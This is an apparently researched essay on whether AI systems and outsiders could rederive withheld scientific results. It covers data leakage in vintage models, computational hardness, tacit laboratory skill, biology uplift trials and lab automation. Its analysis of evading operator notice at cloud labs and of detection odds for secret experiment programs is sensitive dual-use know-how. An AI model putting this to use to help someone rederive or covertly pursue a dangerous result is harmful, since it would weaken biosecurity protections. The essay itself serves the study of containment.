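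Keeping later knowledge out of these models is difficult. Some archived documents have the wrong date, and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany afterward. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which they admit shapes its behavior in ways that don't belong to 1930. If talkie produced a later discovery, they would have to check whether the answer had leaked into its training.

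Failure is also hard to interpret, because the models are weak. Old text exists mainly as scans, and transcription errors slow a model's learning. In one experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, though simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 percent.

The limited supply of old text also restricts how capable a vintage model can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion *tokens* (words and pieces of words), which should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The systems that solved First Proof's problems are far more capable, so a vintage model's failure to find relativity is weak evidence about whether the strongest models could rederive a secret they have never seen.

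Researchers can simulate data instead of using old text, which avoids the risk of later knowledge leaking in. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model for orbital mechanics many imaginary planetary systems that followed Newton's laws. The model learned some regularities, but instead of finding the law of gravity it produced a different wrong law for each system. However, a specialized model of orbits is a poor guide to a general system that can read physics papers and write its own programs.

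### The Einstein Test

In May 2026, a group of researchers proposed a stricter version of Hassabis's idea, called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the AI's developers which one. The system would receive a curated collection of what people knew before the breakthrough. The testers would describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without drawing attention to facts that only hindsight makes important.

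The system could also request any experiment that was possible in that period, and a team of people acting as its research assistants would supply the results. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. The proposal doesn't specify how much time the system should get or how many breakthroughs it should have to reproduce.

The experiments may be the most useful part of the design for containment. Without them, a test might ask for something that reasoning alone can't settle, such as the choice between Einstein's theory and Lorentz's in 1905. Testers could record which experiments a system requested to see how much new data it needed to reach a data-bound result, and compare that with what the original scientists used. If a system needed two experiments where people had needed two hundred, that would be a serious problem for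 containment that relies on the cost of laboratory work.

The test would still supply the problem, as First Proof does. The committee would also know that the problem had a solution, and a system that inferred this from the nature of the test would have a hint that Einstein didn't have.

### Recognizing history without its names

Another way to test a model trained on the history of science is to disguise that history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment on a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI. The model was given five pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one in each pair that reinterpreted the existing concepts. Three pairs came from the history of science, such as relativity against Lorentz's ether theory, and the researchers made up the other two.

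The model was right in 87 percent of 60 trials when the pairs had their ordinary names. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, accuracy fell to 48 percent, about the same as guessing. Removing the statistics as well made little difference, and accuracy was 53 percent.

One recognizable case raised even the disguised score. The model always got relativity right, apparently because the theory's central formula looks the same whatever the symbols are called. Excluding the relativity trials, it was right in 17 of 48 disguised trials, or 35 percent.

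*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer, not judging the explanations. But recall can't fully explain the result, because accuracy also fell from 83 to 25 percent on the two made-up pairs, which had no history to recall. Ordinary names may help a model reason about a problem even when it hasn't seen the answer. An AI system rederiving real findings would have those names, since nobody disguises the vocabulary of published science.

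The experiment used five episodes and a fairly small model, so it doesn't show how the strongest models would do. But it gives good reason to distrust any demonstration in which a modern model "rediscovers" a famous theory. The papers in Reconstruction that came out after the models' training are much better evidence, even though their ideas were less grand.

### Having the right idea without knowing it

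When Co-Scientist ranked the tail hypothesis first, Penadés and Costa knew it was right because they had already done the experiments. An outsider asking the same question would have had a ranked list of hypotheses but no laboratory results to check them against.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that can both propose hypotheses and test them. King's early example is Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, carried them out and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. The models in Reconstruction stopped before choosing any experiments.

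Bayes' theorem gives a rough estimate of how much the missing step, laboratory testing, would help. Suppose that 15 percent of one system's hypotheses and 36 percent of another's are true. These shares are close to the match rates for the best single model and the pipeline, though the real shares could be higher because a hypothesis can be true without matching the paper. Suppose also that a laboratory test comes out positive for 90 percent of true hypotheses and 10 percent of false ones. After one positive test, a hypothesis from the first system has a 61 percent chance of being true, and one from the second has an 84 percent chance. After two independent positive tests, the chances rise to 93 and 98 percent.

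In this example, the pipeline starts with about three times the single model's odds, but each positive test multiplies the odds by nine. One positive test therefore raises the odds more than switching from the single model to the pipeline does. Better hypotheses still save a lot of work because fewer tests are spent on false ones.

AI systems may be worse at discarding hypotheses than at producing them. Bao and colleagues found that every model they tested proposed that an expected effect was absent far less often than human scientists did. A secret program's most useful result may be that a promising approach doesn't work, and an outsider relying on these models could waste months on that approach. But they also found that reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as those of human authors, while older kinds of model tended to repeat each other. Many groups using reasoning models would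 therefore cover more ground than many copies of one older model.

In some parts of physics, theory has strongly supported a conclusion before any experiment confirmed it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives four examples from particle physics, including the charm quark and the Higgs boson. In each case, theorists proposed something new because the existing theory would otherwise have been inconsistent or have predicted reactions that don't happen. Experiments found the particles years or decades later. An AI rederiving results with arguments that strong might not wait for experiments, but few questions in biology or medicine have a theory that constrains the answer so tightly.

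Where theory is weaker, experimental confirmation may be the part of a secret most worth guarding. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Imperial team examined the AI system's five highest-ranked hypotheses. The first was right, but an outsider with the same list would have needed experiments or a one-word leak from the team to learn that.

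## Could some results be too costly to compute?

An outsider who needs no new data may still be unable to finish a derivation because it would take too much computing. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but no computer has come close to working out all of those moves. If a dangerous result were that hard to compute, even a perfect reasoner might be unable to derive it.

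### Finding an answer and checking one

Many answers are much easier to check than to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. To check a proposed group, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. But even 1,000 users form more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group.

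The P versus NP problem is whether solving a problem can be much harder than checking an answer to it. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers it can check that quickly. As of Fortnow's post on December 3, 2026, nobody had proved whether the two classes are the same. Fortnow believes they are different, but he thinks the answer might not matter much in practice, because computers might still solve the cases people care about if they are different, and the method that shows they are the same might be too slow to use.

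For containment, the second possibility is the bigger worry. A problem is hard in the *worst case* if some of its cases are hard, even if *typical* ones are easy. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. No known program can solve some of these lists in a reasonable time, but programs called SAT solvers quickly handle many large ones that arise in practice. Cryptographers need typical cases to be hard, so they build codes on problems such as factoring the product of two huge random primes, whereas nobody chose the facts of nature to be hard to compute.

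An AI system that rederives results may not need the exact answer. Nobody knows a fast method that finds the shortest tour through every list of cities, but for ordinary distances, a known fast method always finds a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest.

Theorems about computational hardness also apply to infinite families of cases, so even a proof that P and NP are different would not show that a guardian's one particular secret is hard to compute.

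### What a blind search costs

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to find any answer that a computer can check, without knowing how to look for it. The search tries every possible program, in rounds. In round *k*, it runs each program of length ℓ, up to *k* bits, for 2^(*k* − ℓ) steps and checks the output, so each extra bit halves a program's running time. If no program is the beginning of another, the programs in round *k* run for at most 2ᵏ steps in total.

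Suppose a program of *L* bits produces the answer in *T* steps, including the check. The program finishes in the first round *k* where 2^(*k* − *L*) is at least *T*. The rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2ᴸ × *T* steps in total, plus some overhead for switching between programs. The search therefore takes on the order of 2ᴸ × *T* steps.

If the programs can read the public record, *L* only has to cover what the record leaves out. Suppose this is 40 bits and the program runs for a million steps. Then 2ᴸ × *T* is about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 35 years on a computer that makes a billion steps a second. Each bit of a useful hint halves the search. Leaking 20 of the 40 bits would shorten it to less than 18 minutes, and withholding 20 more bits would lengthen it to more than 36 million years.

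Even large increases in computing power would extend a blind search only modestly. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that the effective computing power behind AI could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with the sun's entire output. About 12 of those orders come from more efficient training software, which wouldn't speed up a blind search. The other 11 or 20 would let the search reach programs about 37 or 66 bits longer, which is less than the roughly 72 bits in eleven random keyboard characters.

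Levin's figure is an upper bound, and a reasoner may do far better because scientific results have structure that can guide the search. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps with 1,000 possible moves at each, which makes 10⁶⁰ sequences. A reasoner that picks the right move half the time will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. One that picks it 90 percent of the time will succeed about once in eight. If the reasoner can check each move before making the next, even the weaker one has to try only about 40 moves in total. Better judgment can therefore make a search feasible when no realistic amount of extra computing would.

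### Short to state, long to compute

Guidance helps most when a shortcut exists. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced *logical depth* to describe objects that may not have one. An object's logical depth is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces it, or of the fastest program that is nearly as short.

A million zeros are shallow, because a very short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because no program for them is much shorter than the list, and printing a list is quick. A complete table of the best chess moves seems deep. A short program could produce it by working backward from every possible checkmate, but it would take far too long to run, and nobody knows a fast program that is nearly as short.

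Bennett proved that a quick process has only a tiny probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. This seems to help a guardian whose secret is deep, because an outsider would have to repeat the long computation.

However, the public record has depth too, because it holds the results of much past computing, including the weights of open-weight models, and an outsider can start from those. Guardians also can't measure how deep their secret is, since no program can work out, in every case, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. They may know only that their own method of finding it took a long time.

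### What people have already found

A more basic objection to relying on hardness is that people found today's secrets with human brains in years or decades. These cases were therefore solvable, however hard the worst case may be. An AI system that reasons as well as the discoverers did, using no more resources, should be able to solve them too.

The amount of thinking involved was also small by the standards of modern computing. Forethought estimated that one person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. By these figures, the lifetime learning of a thousand scientists would take 1 percent of the computing used in that training run. Both numbers are very rough, and equal amounts of computing don't produce equal insight. Still, it would be odd to say that a result takes too much computing to derive if a few hundred people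 once worked it out. First Proof also showed that a problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how much computing it takes.

The objection fails if the discoverers had something besides ordinary reasoning, such as luck. If 1,000 groups each have a one-in-1,000 chance of stumbling on a result in two years, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. The result is much harder to find than the successful group's two years of work suggest, because a single group starting again would need about 2,000 years on average. But 1,000 AI agents working at human speed could match that effort in two years if their attempts were different enough.

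The discoverers may also have run a very large computer search, which an outsider would have to repeat or find a way around. Or they may have had a large body of private data, in which case the result may be data-bound, and the outsider would be held back by missing data rather than by a lack of computing power.

Hardness therefore better protects results that nobody has found, but nobody has to keep those secret yet. This could change as AI systems make more of the discoveries. Suppose a company finds a dangerous result only after spending a billion dollars on computing. An outsider with a million dollars has to wait for the cost to fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings. At one halving a year, the secret is safe from that outsider for ten years. But between First Proof's second and third batches, the cost of a correct solution from OpenAI's best public model fell more than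 fourfold in four months. If costs kept falling that fast, ten halvings would take about a year and a half. Two batches can't establish a trend, but they suggest that ten years is an overestimate.

### The search for high-ranking curves

Elliptic curves offer a good example of AI searching for something that nobody has found. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. The point *x* = 3, *y* = 5 lies on this curve, because 25 = 27 − 2. Mathematicians are interested in points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent families these points form. Mathematicians can construct the rest of the points from one suitable point in each family.

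Curves of high rank are hard to find. Mathematicians took more than 18 years to get from rank 28 to rank 29, which they reached in August 2024. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used an unreleased Claude model to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. They used a relatively simple prompt, though both already knew the field well.

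By October 17, 2026, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* gives its equation and 32 points. Anyone with a computer can substitute the points into the equation and run a standard calculation to confirm that they are independent. This check takes very little work compared with finding the curve, but it doesn't rule out a 33rd independent point. theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the claim of rank exactly 32 depends on unproved conjectures, and that this is the only known curve of its kind.

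Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, described the race in November as a sign of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches had raised the record by three, using a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, but had not settled whether ranks can grow forever. A few weeks without a new record mean little, since an earlier record stood for 18 years. But if the searchers fail to find a curve of rank 33, they can't tell whether to keep looking or whether no such curve exists. Someone rederiving a secret is better off if they already know from an existence hint that there is something to find.

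### Band gaps and proteins

Physics seems to offer better protection, because exact calculations in it can take too long to be practical. titotal, the computational physicist who criticized the story of the falling apple, gave the band gap as an example in another essay. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, and it determines properties such as the color of an LED. In principle, anyone who knows which atoms a crystal contains and how they are arranged can calculate its band gap from a single equation.

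Because every electron affects every other, describing *N* electrons takes about *K*³ᴺ numbers if a physicist divides space into *K* points in each direction. With ten points and the 28 electrons of a small piece of salt crystal, that is 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal compared a fast one, whose running time grows as *N*³, with a more accurate one, whose time grows as *N*⁴. The times below are for a supercomputer with 128 processor cores.

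| Electrons | Faster method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods are efficient in the sense of P, since their running times grow as fixed powers of *N*. The faster one often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. Even the best version of the slower one was about 8 percent off for diamond. titotal concluded that no existing method could guarantee an error below 1 percent for every material, and that a more intelligent system would not necessarily find one.

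This is a good argument against assuming that a superintelligence can calculate anything. But nobody has proved that a better approximation is impossible, and an outsider may not need 1 percent accuracy. titotal describes how researchers screen materials by discarding 90 percent of the candidates with a rough simulation, then running a more careful one on the rest. Three such rounds reduce 10,000 candidates to ten, which is few enough to make and test.

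Readers of the essay raised protein structure prediction as a counterexample. Calculating how a protein folds by following all its atoms takes a huge amount of computation. Even simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. AlphaFold became useful anyway, because it learned from measured structures and didn't have to solve the worst case. Most proteins in living things have to fold quickly and reliably to be useful, so evolution had probably already selected the easier cases.

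titotal answered that success with one problem doesn't show that another is equally easy, and that AlphaFold is still far from perfect. One reader added that it relies partly on comparing a protein with its evolved relatives, so it may do worse on artificial ones. These are reasonable doubts about band gaps. But a guardian who relies on hardness has to know in advance whether the secret is more like a band gap or more like a protein, and for proteins the theorems about the worst case would have given false comfort.

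### A hypothesis that lasted 27 years

The theorems about proteins were at least true. Guardians may also assume that a problem is hard without proof, as computer scientists did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis until OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted it in October 2026.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it held that there is some constant *c* above zero such that every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes

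2^(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any *c* one might choose.

The fraction shrinks very slowly, however. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when *n* is 65,536, which is no better than trying every combination, and it reaches one half only when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The real algorithm takes even longer to become useful. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store an input that large. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the best practical solvers.

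So the refutation did not make any secret easier to compute, and it did not make every hard problem easier in theory. For example, the algorithm does not improve on the best exact method for the traveling salesman problem, which still takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. Many theorems had shown that other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Those theorems no longer give evidence that the problems are hard, but Fortnow points out that they may still be.

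The refutation does undermine the habit of treating a long record of failure as evidence that a problem is permanently hard. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, including a stronger version of this hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. That forecast was sound and held for ten years. Then, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, one of the company's models found the core of a refutation while producing 14 million tokens of output.

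Fortnow still doesn't expect anyone, human or AI, to settle P versus NP within a lifetime. A reader of the December post replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or even days. If so, the fact that people have failed to solve a problem for 50 years is weak evidence that AI will fail to solve it in the next five years.

Cryptography also depends on certain problems being hard to solve, which nobody has proved. On December 2, 2026, the NSA called for an immediate move to newer encryption. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that AI companies had privately warned the government and that the agency says adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later. The NSA statement quoted in Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, is more cautious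 than the article's headline. The agency said that the companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use, and no company had publicly announced an AI method for breaking today's standard public-key encryption.

If the problem behind an encryption scheme becomes easier to solve, users can switch to a different hard problem. This protects their new messages, but not those that adversaries have already copied. People trying to contain a scientific result have no similar option when someone finds a faster way to compute it, because they can't change the result to make it harder to compute.

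## Do experiments and hands-on skill still protect secrets?

Someone who has correctly derived a result may still be unable to use it. A chemist might work out on paper that a new alloy should be unusually strong but have no furnace to make it in. If the result is data-bound, the outsider needs experiments to find out which of the remaining candidates is right. The procedure may also require skill that nobody has written down, or materials or equipment that are hard to get.

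Different people face different barriers. A university laboratory has skilled staff and good equipment but may lack the decisive measurement, while a rich amateur can buy the equipment but has never used it. The need for measurements, equipment and skill does little to protect a method that runs on an ordinary computer.

### The case for tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made the classic argument that skill is a barrier because weapons designers depend on knowledge that people hold but that isn't captured in words, equations or diagrams. They argued that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and building them again would partly mean reinventing them.

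According to their summary in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project badly underestimated how hard the bomb would be to design and build. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner had advised him not to join the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, saying the design work would hardly be a challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had thought minor.

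The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biological weapons. According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), she argues that the necessary knowledge is harder to get than the materials, and that AI doesn't remove this difficulty because new tools create problems that require new expertise. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that people have predicted since the 1980s that one technology after another would make expertise unnecessary, while a lack of tacit knowledge kept hindering weapons programs. That record is a good reason to distrust the next such prediction, although none of the earlier technologies could examine a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what had gone wrong.

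### How much skill can anyone put into words?

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly." The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters a great deal for AI. A model that has read thousands of manuals and forum posts may be able to piece together a trick that nobody has written down in one place, but a model that produces text can't teach a trick that nobody can write down.

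Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that much tacit knowledge can be written down. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains their proposal to break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model can give useful advice on each. Brent and McKelvey also discuss a terrorist with no scientific training who learned difficult practical chemistry from the internet before language models existed. This case shows that written guidance is sometimes enough, but not how often, because people who try and give up rarely leave a record.

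Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating all laboratory skill as one obstacle. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, estimate how long a beginner needs for each kind:

| Skill | Time to acquire it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
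| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These are judgments based on the writers' laboratory experience, not measurements. If they are roughly right, skill protects a result for only a few months when the procedure is simple and well documented. A withheld procedure is harder for an outsider to carry out, because nobody has published how it goes wrong. Someone who rederives it might need the skills at the bottom of the table almost from the start.

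### Beginners with and without AI

The largest test of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instruction beyond safety training and an introduction to language models.

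The participants worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a standard laboratory virus and measuring RNA. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

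Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also got further before they failed. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect of those models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

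The results for individual tasks suggest that hands-on skill wasn't the main obstacle. Keeping cells alive takes sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55.3 percent of participants with only the internet managed it, as did 68.8 percent of those with AI, who succeeded about six days sooner on average. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Videos of someone doing the work, which anyone can watch, may teach this kind of skill better than text does.

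*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos with only ten participants, all laboratory employees with no biology experience. They tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five people who used ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who used only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck. During preparations, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

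AI helps novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The entire interval is above the 1.42 estimated for laboratory tasks.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

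Tacit knowledge may not explain that whole difference, because the beginners in the Massachusetts trial also got bad advice. Advice can improve much faster than manual skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in November 2026. They looked at the DNA task, in which people first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable way to join them. The original analysis suggested that nearly everyone had solved this first part, which could be done without lab work, because 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, and the other 44 seemed to have failed in the lab work.

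Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, about twice the 20 percent success rate among all 60. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since people who could spot the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory, but it leaves much less for tacit knowledge to explain.

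Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. The participants in 2025 mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. We therefore can't infer from the trial how much current models would help.

Trials of this kind take so long that their results tend to be outdated by the time they come out. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running one about every six months and also piloting ways to test experts. Experts are the more worrying group if using a secret takes judgment, because they can tell good advice from bad and already have the manual skills that a model can't supply.

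Even if AI helps beginners a lot, the overall danger might not rise in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical later trial, in which AI made beginners five times as successful, with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. One simple assumption that gives this result is that a quarter of the risk comes from people now held back by lack of skill, since making that quarter five times as large doubles the total.

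### A rule for when to stop pouring

A person who lacks skill can also try to get a machine to do the work. This matters for tacit knowledge because somebody or something must first write down what the machine does.

In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm on an ordinary laboratory bench. The model wrote its own programs for the arm, checked each step with instruments such as a balance, and saved what worked for the next run. It first took more than 21 minutes to pour 20 grams of liquid, but less than nine by the third run, which had a new target and the cup in a different place. Across the repeated tasks, the time fell by 22 to 59 percent.

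In one task, the robot arm had to split water between two dishes. The model measured how much water still arrived after the arm had stopped pouring, and saved a rule to stop 0.8 grams early, which it later changed to 1.2 grams. People learn this by feel and would struggle to explain it, but the model stored it as a number in a file. Another laboratory could copy the file in a second, though it would have to adjust the number for its own cups and robot.

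Robots still leave a lot of work to people. In the same experiments, an operator refilled containers, swapped vessels and changed cables. The five tasks covered types of operation that make up 55 to 63 percent of the steps in three collections of laboratory procedures, and the rest were untested. Xu and colleagues also cite an automated chemistry laboratory where AI agents sent 607 protocols to the machines. Experts judged that the machines could have carried out only 24.9 percent of them.

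Long procedures are hard because every step has to work. A 20-step procedure succeeds about 82 percent of the time if each step works 99 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the time if each step works 90 percent of the time. If a robot can check each step and repeat a failed one without ruining the sample, then even at 90 percent it needs only about 22 attempts on average to complete all 20 steps. *BioAgent* (2026) reports success rates of 84 to 100 percent on handling skills such as picking up a pipette, compared with 36 to 82 percent for three earlier methods. Each rate comes from 50 trials, though, and a robot that fails one time in twenty would still get through 50 trials without a failure about 8 percent of the time.

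Where automation works, it completes more experiments per day. *Infrastructure First* (2026) describes a robot station that completes 40 to 45 experiments a day, compared with 12 to 15 for a skilled person. The robot moves no faster than a person, but it doesn't tire. Setting up such equipment has also become easier. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) reports that specifying one crystallization procedure with an AI agent took at least 140 clicks and keystrokes instead of about 3,800.

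These are mostly demonstrations by the people who built the systems, on procedures they chose. *LabVLA* (2026) acknowledges that its robot can only attempt a fixed procedure and that its test scores are far below what anyone would trust in a real laboratory. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Patrick Sisson (2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock but still depend on people to repair them. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026), Hall covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it at the bench.

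An outsider might also use someone else's laboratory. Xu and colleagues mention ChemCrow, an AI agent that planned four chemical syntheses and ran them on a cloud-connected platform. A remote laboratory like this supplies both skill and equipment, so it could weaken both barriers. But its operators can see what customers order, so an outsider using it to work on a secret would risk being noticed if the operators review orders.

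### Choosing the next experiment

Good reasoning can't replace a missing measurement, but in the earlier example with 1,024 candidates, a well-designed plan cut the number of experiments from about 512 to ten. The question is whether AI systems can design such plans.

Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, built a system that tries to. A language model proposes equations that might describe some process, such as how a drug slows down an enzyme. Ordinary statistical software fits each equation to the data so far and works out how probable it is. The system then picks the experimental conditions *x* with the highest expected information gain:

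*a*(*x*) = E[log *p*(*Y* | *x*, *M*, *Θ*) − log *q*(*Y* | *x*)]

*Y* is the outcome, *M* is one of the candidate equations, and *Θ* is its constants. The first term measures how strongly that equation predicts the outcome, and *q* is the average prediction of all the candidates. When every candidate predicts the same thing, the two terms are equal and the experiment is useless. It is most useful when the candidates make confident predictions that disagree.

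Suppose there are two equally likely candidates and an experiment that comes out positive or negative. If one candidate gives a positive result a 90 percent chance and the other gives it 10 percent, the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. If the chances are 60 and 40 percent, the gain is only 0.03 bits. One run of the first experiment is expected to yield about 18 times as much information as one run of the second.

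On four sets of simulated problems, the system had lower final prediction errors than the competing AI systems and found the exact form of the hidden law more often. Its most striking result, a 4.7-fold reduction in error, came from a separate test in which every method used the same randomly chosen data, so the choice of experiments played no part. The gain came from fitting and comparing equations properly instead of letting the language model guess. Yuh and colleagues tested the system's method of choosing experiments on two of the four sets. It gave the lowest final error on both, but on one of them the other methods, including random choice, nearly caught up given enough data. On that set, choosing experiments well saved time but revealed little that a patient outsider would have missed.

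AI does worse with real laboratory records than with simulated experiments, which never get contaminated and give results immediately. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records a laboratory had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

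The score may be a little harsh, since the criteria follow what the laboratory decided and another choice might have been as good. Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints brought out knowledge the agents already had, which should worry anyone guarding a secret. If an outsider's AI needs only such a hint to find the right experiment, a small leak about which direction worked could save months of laboratory time.

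### Fewer experiments leave fewer traces

Experiments take time that thinking cannot eliminate. The bacteria in the Los Alamos pilot had to grow overnight, so the task took about three days. Ten such experiments would take a month if each depended on the one before, but three days if a laboratory could run them all at once.

Experiments also leave traces, which a derivation on a private computer mostly doesn't. Somebody has to order supplies, rent a room, run equipment and get rid of waste, and colleagues or neighbors may wonder what is going on. If each experiment independently has a 0.5 percent chance of alerting someone who can act on it, the chance of going unnoticed is about 95 percent for a program of ten experiments and about 8 percent for a program of 512.

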